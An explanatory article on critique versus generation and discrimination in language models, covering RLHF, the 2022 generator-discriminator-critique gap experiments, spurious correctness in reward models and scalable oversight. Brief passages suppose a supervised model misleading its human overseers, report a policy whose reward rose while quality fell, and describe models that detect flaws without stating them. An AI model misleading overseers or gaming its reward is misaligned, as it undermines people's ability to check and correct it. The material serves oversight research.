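# Critique and generation in language models, and whether critique can be developed first

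## Producing an answer, judging it and saying what is wrong with it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can write an answer to a question, which researchers call generation. It can also judge whether a given answer is good or flawed (discrimination) and explain what the flaw is (critique). One model can do all three, but not equally well. For example, it may rate an answer as poor but fail to give any objection that a reader would accept.

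Critique interests AI safety researchers because developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and a written critique can point out mistakes that a human judge would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI paper, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) called for more work on improving critique relative to generation and discrimination. They expected this to lead directly to better-aligned models, meaning models that behave as people intend.

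### How a model learns from human judgements

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. At the end of this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that begins with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

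Much of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it picks up the format. Next, people compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict, as a number, how much people would like any given answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI established this method with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous. Today it is one part of a longer process. In mathematics and programming, developers also train against automatic checks such as an answer key, and many teams let AI models do some or all of the comparing. As Lambert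 notes, nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements they use.

RLHF depends on the fact that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. People pick the best of the answers they are shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong. If people keep missing a certain kind of error, the reward model will give high scores to answers that contain it, and the language model will learn to write more of them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes this danger for tasks such as finding every bug in a large program or every factual mistake in a long essay. Two years later, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtler as the model improved, which made the comparisons behind RLHF much harder for its human trainers.

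### The Minecraft summary

Saunders and colleagues trained their models on a family of tasks that give the basic terms a precise meaning. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the narrator of a short story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarise the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king as its main character, but leaves out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

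Producing that summary is generation. In the discrimination task, the model receives the question and the answer and outputs "yes" if the answer contains flaws and "no" if it doesn't. Here the correct output is "yes". The model assigns a probability to each word, so researchers can also compute a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When the task is only to judge whether an answer is correct, papers usually call the same ability verification.

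The critique task is to state the flaw itself. In the example, the critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A reader can check this against the last words of the story in a few seconds. OpenAI instructed the contractors who wrote sample critiques to make each one specific and limit it to one issue, so a remark that the answer "could be better" did not qualify. The contractors also graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it.

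A further task is to judge, given the question, the answer and the critique, whether the critique is valid and helpful. This is necessary because a model prompted for a critique will produce one even when the answer is perfect. A critic that reports a problem that does not exist has hallucinated a flaw. Even a critique of a real problem can be useless. One summary in the OpenAI data misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the largest model wrote several critiques of it. One gave the correct spelling, and the model scored its helpfulness at about 0.7. Two others proposed adding an "l" or an "a" to the word, and the model scored them below 0.2. A human checker agreed with the model on all three. The bar for "helpful" can be low, since the summary was about American human rights policy and the helpful critique only corrected a spelling mistake.

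The last task is refinement, which means rewriting an answer to improve it. The refined summary places the story in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and otherwise barely changes. Saunders and colleagues distinguish between refinement that uses a critique and refinement that uses only the question and the old answer. Experiments need both kinds because a capable model may improve a draft without a critique, so a better second draft alone doesn't show that the critique helped.

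These abilities don't necessarily improve together, as the OpenAI paper illustrates with everyday examples. Most people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but would find it hard to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false. But finding faults in a poor plot tends to be easier than writing a good one. Researchers measure a model's performance on the three tasks on one scale and call the differences generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

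### What a critique adds, whose answer it concerns and who reads it

A score and a critique may rest on the same judgement, but they carry different information. A score can rank two essays. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score cannot show that the lower-ranked essay reads well but skips half the question, or which edit would help. A human reviewer can also do little to check a bare score of 0.4, but if a critique mentions the word "Minecraft", anyone can look for that word.

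*Critique-GRPO* (2025) provides some evidence that feedback in words can help where numerical rewards have not. Its experiments took models already trained on numerical rewards and selected the training questions they still got wrong in all four attempts. Given feedback in words, the models corrected some of these answers, even when the feedback contained only a verdict of right or wrong. By the definition above, such a verdict is discrimination expressed as a sentence. Part of the benefit must therefore come from the prompt to try again, and the experiment does not show that a diagnosis is always what helps.

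Whose answer the model critiques also matters. *RealCritic* (2025) separately tests self-critique, in which a model critiques its own answer, and cross-critique, in which it critiques another model's. Of the models tested, only o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, improved its answers through self-critique.

A model might overlook its own error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because something about the answer being its own gets in the way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error (say, that 1 + 1 is 3) appeared in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the other it appeared in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

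$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct their own errors, since they corrected identical ones from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot.

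Planted errors differ somewhat from a model's own errors, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them, the models caught only about 4% to 11%. They may well have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge. The figures may also understate how well current systems do this, because the training data of reasoning models is full of words such as "wait" and "however", which were almost absent from older datasets.

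The reader of a critique may be a person or the generator, and the two have different needs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, ran into this at OpenAI when they built a critic model, meaning a language model trained or prompted to write critiques, to review computer code. An automatic check used during training should catch as many errors as possible, and a false alarm there costs little. A programmer who gets false alarms stops reading the reviews. Trębacz and colleagues therefore wanted the reviewer to make only comments with a high value of

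$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ is the cost that a true finding saves, $V$ is the effort a person spends checking the comment, and $F$ is the damage from a false one. By this measure a correct remark about a typo in somebody's private notebook can be worth less than nothing. They accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs as the price of being believed.

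A critique is useful to a generator if it makes the next draft better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trains critics on this measure. The model that wrote the answer revises it several times using the critique, and the critique's reward is the share of revisions that a judge model rates better than the original, with ties counting half. Training a small critic on this reward raised the share of better revisions from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the same critic on the judge's choices of the best critiques raised it only to 72.3%, so a critique that a judge rates highly does not necessarily help a generator improve its answer.

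Kim and colleagues object to judging critiques by counting better revisions, since a strong model may improve its draft while ignoring the critique. They held the answer and the reviser fixed and swapped in larger critics. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved on average. When they kept the critique fixed and swapped in a larger reviser, the revisions improved a good deal. Models did all the judging, so these results don't establish what a human reader would find useful. They do mean that improvement in a model's drafts cannot be used to measure how well a critique helps a person see what is wrong with them.

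### Search, oversight and the order of development

The simplest way to turn good judgement into good answers is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that the generator itself doesn't change. AI companies use related techniques in expensive versions of their chatbots. The judge can be a reward model, a discriminator or a person reading critiques. Saunders and colleagues also applied the method to critiques, sampling several and keeping the one that the model rated most helpful. Best-of-N makes it hard in practice to separate the ability to judge from the ability to answer, because a developer with a better judge can immediately get better answers from the same generator.

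Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two earlier definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In a talk on the OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz described the goal as making sure that people's ability to check code grows as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

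People want AI help where their own judgement is unreliable, but they need judgement to know whether the help is any good. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a dependency trap. Critique avoids it only to the extent that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it, as Saunders and colleagues openly assume. In the experiments of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early critic model, CriticGPT, helped people find problems in RLHF data. It was research for simpler tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it was not suitable for deployment. Their own code reviewer is in daily use at OpenAI, where it reads every code change proposed inside the company, and Trębacz describes it as scalable oversight in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, however, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol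 in production. Presumably this refers to more formal schemes, such as debates between models in front of a judge.

Differential technological development is the idea of speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen reprints and examines in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). The argument is that a profitable technology is hard to ban for good, but people may still be able to influence which technology arrives first. Bostrom wanted vaccines and antiviral drugs to come before new biological weapons. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues compare the approach to advancing low-emission technologies to curb climate change. For AI, Forethought prefers speeding up the safer applications to slowing the risky ones in *Appendices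 to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), on the grounds that this provokes less opposition and anyone can start doing it.

It is hard to decide which technologies are safe. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but also gives a country less to fear from striking first. Critique may have a similar problem. A critic that shows a reviewer a hidden bug in a program can also show it to the model that wrote the program, and the next version of that model may be more capable but no easier to oversee.

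The case for developing critique first therefore depends on three questions. Can developers improve a model's critique without improving its generation by about as much? When critique improves, does that help people oversee AI, or does it mostly lead to better answers? Would shifting the balance towards critique lower the risk from AI?

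## Measuring the gaps between the three abilities

To find out whether critique can move ahead of generation, researchers have to measure both on the same scale, but the obvious scores use different scales. A model might answer 60% of questions correctly, sort 80% of answers correctly into good and flawed, and write critiques that people find helpful half of the time. Subtracting one of these percentages from another isn't meaningful, because random guessing would sort answers with 50% accuracy, while 50% may be an excellent result for answering hard questions.

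### One scale for three abilities

Saunders and colleagues solved this by measuring how much each ability improves the model's answers. The generation score, G, is the average quality of a single answer. The other two scores use best-of-N sampling with different judges. For the discrimination score, D, the model's discriminator picks the answer it rates least likely to contain flaws. For the critique score, C, the model writes a critique of each of the N answers. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe flaw is chosen. An invalid critique counts as no flaw. Where a program (the "oracle") can check critiques, it replaces the person.

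The gaps are the differences between these scores:

$$\text{GD gap} = D - G \qquad \text{GC gap} = C - G \qquad \text{CD gap} = D - C$$

A positive GD gap means the model can get better answers by judging its own. A positive GC gap means its critiques help a person pick better ones. The CD gap, or discriminator-critique gap, is how much more the model's own judgement helps in picking answers than the flaws it can state.

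Suppose that a generator is right 60% of the time and draws two independent answers. Both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so the choice matters only in the other 48%, where one is right and one is wrong. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs and the critique route does so in 70%, then

$$D = 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.80 = 74.4\%$$

$$C = 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.70 = 69.6\%$$

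When G is 60%, the GD gap is 14.4 points, the GC gap is 9.6 and the CD gap is 4.8. A perfect judge would reach only 84%, because both answers are wrong in the other 16% of cases.

Summaries are not simply right or wrong, so for these Saunders and colleagues also used win rates. People compared the chosen answer with an ordinary single answer from the same model. G is then 50% by definition, since a model's answers beat its own answers half of the time. There is a ceiling too. Take the single answer to be one of the N. With probability 1/N it is also the best of them, so the comparison is a tie and counts half. Otherwise a perfect judge's choice wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

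$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

For N = 2, which Saunders and colleagues used in their main results, this is 75%. Ties between answers of equal quality lower it further. When answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy, so the invented example gives 57.2% for D and 54.8% for C. The CD gap of 4.8 points in accuracy becomes 2.4 points in win rate, so a small gap in win rate can reflect a sizeable difference in judgement.

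Best-of-N has two advantages over counting a discriminator's correct verdicts. Larger models write fewer flawed answers, so their discriminators judge a different mix of good and bad answers, and their accuracy can't be compared with that of smaller models' discriminators. A discriminator can also score well across many questions by recognising which questions are hard, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

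Saunders and colleagues also trained each model on all the tasks together. If the generator and the critic had been separate models, a gap between them might only have shown that one had learned something the other had not.

### What the 2022 experiments found

The experiments used five models of increasing capability on summarisation and on four synthetic tasks whose answers and critiques a program could check. In the addition task, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and give the correct one. For example, if the model answered 1,505,629 for 505,579 + 900,050, a correct critique would say that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the model had to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula held, and a critique had to name a clause that failed. In the third task, the model put a list of words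 in alphabetical order, and a critique could name two neighbouring words in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word. In the last task, the model answered several multiple-choice questions about one passage from the reading dataset RACE, and a critique had to pick out a wrong answer and correct it.

The GD and GC gaps were positive throughout, except where a model could not do the task at all, so both judging and critiquing could improve on a single answer. The CD gap was positive on summarisation and 3-SAT but negative on addition, RACE and, in an appendix, alphabetising.

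The effect of scale also varied by task. On summarisation, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, but their discrimination improved by about as much, so the CD gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The gap may have shrunk with size on most of the synthetic tasks, but on RACE it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close the CD gap in general.

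A negative CD gap probably arises because a person or oracle checks the model's critiques, while the discriminator gets no such help. When the model writes a critique, it can guess at a flaw it has little confidence in, and the checker discards the guess if it is wrong. A negative gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the model can explain flaws it cannot detect.

To see the size of this effect, suppose a critic cannot tell good answers from bad and simply guesses at a flaw in each. Its guess is correct for 40% of wrong answers and always invalid for right ones. In a mixed pair, the checker therefore confirms a flaw in the wrong answer 40% of the time, and the right answer wins. In the other 60%, both critiques are invalid and the choice is random, so the right answer wins half the time. The right answer therefore wins 40% + 30% = 70% of mixed pairs, which matches the figure for the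 critique route in the earlier example even though this critic has no ability to discriminate.

This benefit is real, because a person who checks critiques in practice would get it too. But it means that C measures the model and its checker together, and that a positive CD gap appears despite the checker's help. Saunders and colleagues expected the advantage to fade in very large models, which should learn to predict whether a person will accept a critique. They also tried replacing the person in C with the model's own helpfulness score. On summarisation, this version did about as well as the original. They suspected that the same change would turn the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks positive, but did not test this.

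Critique can also overtake discrimination in other ways. Writing out a critique may help a model work out whether the answer is flawed, just as writing out the steps helps with arithmetic. A critic that searches through many possible objections also uses more computation than a discriminator that outputs one word.

On summarisation, using more critiques did not close the gap with the discriminator. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but still seemed to fall short of it. In another test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from ones that contractors had written to mislead. Scoring each summary by its most helpful critique worked better as the number of critiques rose, but levelled off below the discriminator. This may be partly because the helpfulness score can favour small but indisputable complaints over serious ones.

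### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

In its plain-language account of these results, OpenAI took the positive gap on summaries as a sign that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". This matters most for oversight if the supervised model might mislead people, because an equally capable critic would then have to point out what those people had missed.

Saunders and colleagues point out, though, that the gap on summaries might arise because the discriminator has learned to associate a particular contractor's writing style with flawed summaries. It would then be right more often than chance without having found any flaw that it could state. The synthetic tasks have no contractors, so the positive gap on 3-SAT must have another cause. 3-SAT is therefore cleaner evidence for the hidden-knowledge interpretation, even though it is the less realistic task.

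Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. A judgement can rest on many weak signs, each slightly more common in bad answers than in good ones, but none of which a reader would accept as an objection. Such statistical judgements are often correct but hard to justify. Saunders and colleagues accept that the CD gap could therefore stay large even after much effort to reduce it, and that critiques cannot reveal problems detected only in this way.

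On other tasks, putting a problem into words is not the main difficulty. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on recommendation requests with a faulty premise. For instance, a user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type size. A good assistant would point this out instead of inventing the missing fact. On average, the models' final answers pointed out the problem in only 51.5% of cases.

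Even the best models mentioned the problem only about 60% of the time. Once they had mentioned it, most models explained it well. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying the cause. The flaws were in requests, and nobody had asked the models for a critique, so the figures do not measure a CD gap. They also cannot show whether a model that didn't mention the problem had noticed it.

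Critique may even have an advantage over discrimination where people do not know the truth. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to call code with this hole safe, because people had labeled such code safe. A critic trained to write objections that people can confirm might still point out the hole, and a programmer could then check it. Comparing the two abilities using the human labels would then give the wrong result.

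### Later definitions leave critique out

Since 2022 researchers have mostly studied a related quantity, the generation-verification gap, which is the amount by which a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator $f$. A verifier $g$ scores the answers, and the system gives more weight to those with high scores or discards those with low ones. If $f_g$ stands for the answers after this selection, the gap is

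$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, this is in effect the GD gap, with filtering in place of best-of-N. Song and colleagues noticed that a generator with 99% accuracy leaves room for a gap of only one point, however good the verifier. They therefore added a relative version, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{J(f_g) - J(f)}{J_{\max} - J(f)}$$

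Neither version isolates the discriminator's skill. Suppose that all questions are equally hard and that the discriminator from the invented example still picks the right answer in 80% of mixed pairs as the generator improves from 60% to 90% accuracy. The absolute gap falls from 14.4 points to 5.4, because mixed pairs become rarer, while the relative gap rises from 36% to 54%. The CD gap would also fall, from 4.8 points to 1.8. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, since all three gaps can change even though the discriminator's skill stays the same.

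The measured gap also depends on how the researcher asks for a verdict. Song and colleagues used three methods: the probability that a model assigned to the word "Correct", scores or yes-or-no verdicts given after written reasons, and knockout tournaments between pairs of answers. For one small model, Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with the probability of "Correct" and 1.3 with a yes or no after written reasons. Only the final score affected the result, so a verifier that gave a correct score and a nonsensical explanation did as well as one that had found the error.

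Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate gaps by their source. A gap may arise because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, because checking a solution takes less computation than finding one, or because people and models can appreciate writing that they could not produce. For facts, they define generative utility, $U_G$, as the probability that the model gives the correct answer when a user asks for it. Verification utility covers a user who proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the user's proposal is wrong, then

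$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

A model can score well on this without any knowledge. If users are wrong only 10% of the time, a model that accepts everything scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best trivial strategy:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a model accepts 85% of right answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones. If users are wrong half of the time, its corrected score is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. If they are wrong 10% of the time, its corrected score is 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.05, so it does worse than a model that always agrees. The corrected score is useful for telling knowledge from guessing, but it isn't on the same scale as $U_G$, because with $\alpha$ at one half it cannot exceed 0.5, while $U_G$ can reach 1.

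For a model that checks its own answers, Davidson and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the model's own error rate and subtract $U_G$ from the uncorrected score. Guessing is then a problem again, because a model that is right 10% of the time and rejects every answer would score 0.9, for an apparent gap of 0.8. Having the model choose among several answers avoids this, since a judge that rejects them all can't choose between them.

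In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to the 2022 one. A model writes N stories, compares them in pairs and selects the one that wins most often. The gap is the quality of this story minus the average quality of a single story, which is equivalent to D − G. This definition doesn't include a critique either. They measured the gap on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-5.2 as the final judge of quality, and found it positive from N = 2 upwards.

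A benchmark for critiques can end up measuring discrimination. According to *RealCritic*, the earlier CriticBench had models write an analysis followed by a verdict, and counted the critique as good whenever the verdict was correct. An analysis that invented a flaw would therefore have passed if the answer was wrong for some other reason.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

No published study appears to have repeated Saunders and colleagues' CD gap measurement on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still cite the 2022 gap, but it is unknown whether the gap has grown, shrunk or vanished in current models.

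The closest recent evidence comes from work on reward models that write out reasons before choosing between two answers. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example of two judgements that both correctly preferred answer A, so a benchmark that counts only verdicts would give both full marks. One judgement identified the decisive error in answer B, a unit conversion mistake. The other accepted B's wrong result of "about 5 minutes" as correct and preferred A largely for its presentation.

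*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. For each pair of answers, Gemini 3 Pro used the human verdicts to write a reference explanation of why one was better. Gemini then checked whether the tested model's reasons included the decisive ones from that explanation. Lai and colleagues call the share of correct verdicts that failed this check "spurious correctness". The results for models from late 2025 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, were as follows.

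| Model | Correct verdicts | Of these, wrong reasons | Correct verdicts, reasoning mode | Of these, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 20.5% | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 34.9% |

The models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but some models gave wrong reasons more often than others. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models give wrong reasons less often, and that reasoning at length before answering helps. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse in reasoning mode on all three datasets they tried. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate of wrong reasons, at 5.6%, but its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself.

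A reward model's reasons can matter for training even when its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues used two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train copies of the same small model. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. This comparison used only two reward models, so other differences between them could explain the result.

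In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with reasons that people had written. They split each person's explanation into separate points, asked 19 models for their five most important reasons, and counted how many of the human points each model found. They did not let one vague reason count for several points. Even the best models found only about 40% of these points.

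OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for the reasons it gave was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the answer that people preferred. Of the four points that people had raised, o3 found three, including that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini found none of them and praised the better answer for its emoji and for a heading that labelled the advertisements as within the limit, without counting the characters.

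The two studies measure different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about the best models. Lai and colleagues test whether a model found the decisive reasons, while Wang and colleagues test whether it found every reason that people listed. A model may also give good reasons that the people did not think of, but the second measure gives no credit for these.

Neither figure can be used as a measure of the CD gap. A model that chose at random would be right half of the time without having a good reason for any of its correct verdicts, so spurious correctness includes lucky guesses as well as knowledge that the model failed to express. These studies do show that two models can discriminate equally well but differ widely in the reasons they give. A developer who tracks only the accuracy of verdicts would miss this difference.

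### Datasets with known flaws

All of these measurements depend on knowing what the real flaws are. In the summarisation experiments, the contractors who supplied the ground truth sometimes missed flaws. To deal with this problem, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist fields, including law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it.

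Each model judged whether a solution was correct and identified any error. Another model then checked whether that error matched the one the expert had described. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. The same pattern appeared with o3 and o3-mini, but here experts knew the answer.

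The best model on each dataset did fairly well at both tasks. On the medical questions, the best scores were 0.94 for detecting flawed solutions and 0.80 for naming the error, against 0.55 and 0.34 for a single clinician. On the science questions, they were 0.80 and 0.69. Subtracting one score from the other does not give a CD gap, because the two are on different scales. The detection score is an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms across correct and flawed solutions, while the naming score is the share of flawed solutions whose error the model identified. On the mathematics questions, the naming score is even slightly higher than the detection score.

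A perfect score for naming errors may not be possible either. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from disagreement about which error to name, so the gap between 69% and 79% is a better measure of what the models missed than the gap between 69% and 100%.

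The science dataset could be used for a new measurement of the CD gap because it holds equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions. A researcher could pair a correct and a flawed solution to the same question, let a model's discriminator choose between them, and then repeat the choice using only the model's critiques that match the expert's notes. This would put both results on one scale. The measurement would still cover only flaws that experts planted, which may differ from the ones that models make.

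For their hardest test, Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that correctly judged whether a computer program worked but gave the wrong reasons. They asked models and human experts what was wrong with each argument. The best model succeeded 40% of the time and the experts 26%. The low human score partly reflects disagreement among the experts. But both people and models often overlooked faulty reasoning when the conclusion was correct, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people to check a critic's reasons.

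## Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for overseeing AI with critiques assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Where people can't judge an answer unaided, it also assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's 2022 critique paper, makes both points in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The critic must also find the serious flaws, because people can't confirm a flaw that nobody reports.

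### P and NP

Computer science has an exact version of the idea that checking is easier. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if the proof takes very long to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

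The logic puzzle 3-SAT is in NP. One puzzle in the OpenAI experiments had nine true-or-false variables, and so 2⁹ = 512 possible answers. With 100 variables, there would be about 10³⁰. A computer can check any one answer by reading through the clauses once.

The size of the gap depends on the problem, and Saunders and colleagues use hash functions as an example. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. There is no gap in computing the code, because the obvious way to check it is to compute it again. The gap is large for the reverse problem, finding a text that produces a given code. With a good 256-bit hash function, no known method is much better than trying about 2²⁵⁶ texts, but checking a text takes only one computation.

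Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do. If they were equal, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. The question was still open when Basu and Sabin wrote in late November 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebraic formulas that Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would only concern how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, not whether a particular answer is easy enough for a busy reviewer to check.

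### What people could supervise with a critic's help

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use these classes to compare ways of training a model, building on earlier work on debate between AI systems. They treat the person as a computer that can solve only problems in P and the model as a computer with unlimited computing power, then ask which problems the person could train the model to solve.

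A model that learns by imitating people's answers is limited to P, because people have to solve each problem themselves. If people evaluate the model's answers instead, the model can reach NP, because people only have to check the solutions it finds. It can also reach co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly.

A critic extends this further. Suppose that a city wants to place its fire stations so that an engine can reach every street within eight minutes, even if any ten of the city's 1,000 roads are closed. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten roads, so nobody can check a plan against all of them. But a critic can name ten roads and a street, and a person with a map can work out the fastest remaining route. A good plan is one for which no such critique succeeds:

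$$\exists\,\text{plan}\;\;\forall\,\text{critique}:\ \text{the critique fails}$$

Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with P and has NP and co-NP at its first level. If people can't check the critiques either, another model can critique those, which gives the third level. A debate with enough turns would reach PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a huge amount of time.

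Having people improve the model's answers may not reach beyond P at all, because people have to write the better answers themselves. Saunders and colleagues therefore expect this approach to become less useful as models get stronger.

The comparison describes what supervision could achieve with a perfect critic and a person who checks without mistakes. A real critic may not find the ten roads. The fire station problem also has an exact test for success, which most work people want from AI lacks.

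### Writing a program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample to the idea that checking is generally easier than producing. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But checking whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of the verdict. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "halts" and stop if the verdict was "loops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

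Wentworth points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore show that checking is easier than producing only among problems chosen for being easy to check, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that people's intuition comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, it is hard to confirm that it is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one whose halting is easier to check.

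This reply works for the halting example. In 3-SAT, the solver and the checker work on the same puzzle. In Wentworth's example, the writer can choose one easy program, while the checker has to handle any program someone could write. The checker can remove this disadvantage by accepting only answers that come with evidence. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the checker requires the factors as well. For halting, the checker could require a program without loops. That would reject many good programs, but the customer only needs one.

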